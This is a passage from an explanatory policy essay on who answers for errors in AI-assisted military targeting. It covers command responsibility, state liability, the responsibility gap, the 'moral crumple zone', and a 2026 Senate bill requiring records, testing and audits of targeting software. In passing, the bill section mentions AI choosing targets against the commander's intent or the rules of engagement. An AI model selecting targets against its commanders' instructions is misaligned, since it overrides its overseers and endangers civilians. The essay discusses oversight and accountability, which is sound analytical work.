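An agency could publicly report each year, without revealing individual targets, how many recommendations its reviewers received and rejected, how long they typically took to review one, and how many planted errors they caught. It could also send an inspector general a cryptographic hash of each record as soon as a decision is made, as proposed for treaty inspections, so that the inspector general could detect any later change to the record.

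### Who answers for an error in law

Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and customary law require commanders to try to prevent their subordinates from violating the law of war. A commander can be criminally responsible if she knew, or should have concluded from information she had, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a war crime, and she failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

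This rule fits software errors badly, because a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If the officer who reviewed the warehouse honestly believed it held drones, there is usually no war crime for the commander to answer for. The commander may be responsible for her own decision if she knew the target was civilian or, in some courts, if she was reckless. She could also face military discipline for negligence. Once she has learned from an audit that her reviewers catch only 4 percent of errors, she can hardly claim that relying on them was a reasonable precaution.

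A state can be responsible even if no officer is found guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States joined, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation when it breaks the rules. But a reasonable mistake after proper precautions may not break them, and often no court can hear the claim. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air Flight 655. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

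### The responsibility gap and the nearest operator

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons. The programmers can't foresee everything such a weapon will do, the commander doesn't control its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. With decision-support software, a person makes the final choice, so this problem should be smaller. But it can still be unfair to hold that person responsible if they had no realistic way of noticing the software's error.

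The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers, because the operator takes the blame and protects the system and its makers. Her argument fits the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who was reportedly watching a video on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that needed her only occasionally.

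Sparrow and Elish can both be right, because Sparrow writes about who deserves blame and Elish about who gets it. An army could convict the reviewer who approved the warehouse even if she never had a fair chance to notice the old date.

The main reply is that commanders already answer for tools they don't fully understand. A ship's captain isn't expected to be able to explain the code in her missiles, but she answers for using them within tested limits, checking what she can, and stopping when something seems wrong. This argument is convincing for a weapon whose failure rate is known and fairly stable. It is less convincing when engineers have just updated the software, nobody has measured its errors in the region where it is being used, and the reviewer has 20 seconds. In that case, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who approved the update and set the pace of review.

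The department could reduce the gap by naming, before a system enters use, who is responsible for the data, the tests, the display, the reviewers' workload and the final decision. Just Security reports that a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. This would ensure that someone is responsible, but a commander who can't change the software or get more reviewers could be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

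### Senator Kelly's bill on human responsibility

On June 4, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. According to Just Security, this comes closer than any of the other senators' bills to defining meaningful human control.

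The bill has stronger record-keeping requirements than most of the other proposals. Systems would have to keep target selection data, decision logic "and human operator actions" in enough detail for a later review. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of AI choosing targets against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. Errors that reviewers caught before an attack would therefore add to the evidence on how often the software is wrong. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal, and the Pentagon would model its incident reporting on aviation safety. The bill would also establish a civilian-harm office under the defense secretary.

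The Pentagon's testing office would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision before the military fielded it. Before certification, a separate team would have to try to jam or deceive the weapon. The office would also have to publish standards for how well people and machines perform together. The proposed cut to the office's budget would make this work harder.

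The bill's main weakness is its qualifications. The design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design". Engineers who build a weapon without a way to stop it could argue that a stop control isn't appropriate given the design. The bill also sets no minimum review time and no penalty for breaking its rules. Although its title refers to responsibility, it covers what an officer must be able to do and doesn't specify who is accountable for her mistakes.

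Kelly's office announced the bill in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, together with another that would study AI's effect on soldiers' skills. The Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of the responsibility bill into its draft defence act. The Arms Control Association's summary of that draft mentions records of target selection data and logic but not of operator actions. If the negotiators leave out operator actions, an auditor could see why the software chose the warehouse but might have no record that the reviewer looked at it for 40 seconds.
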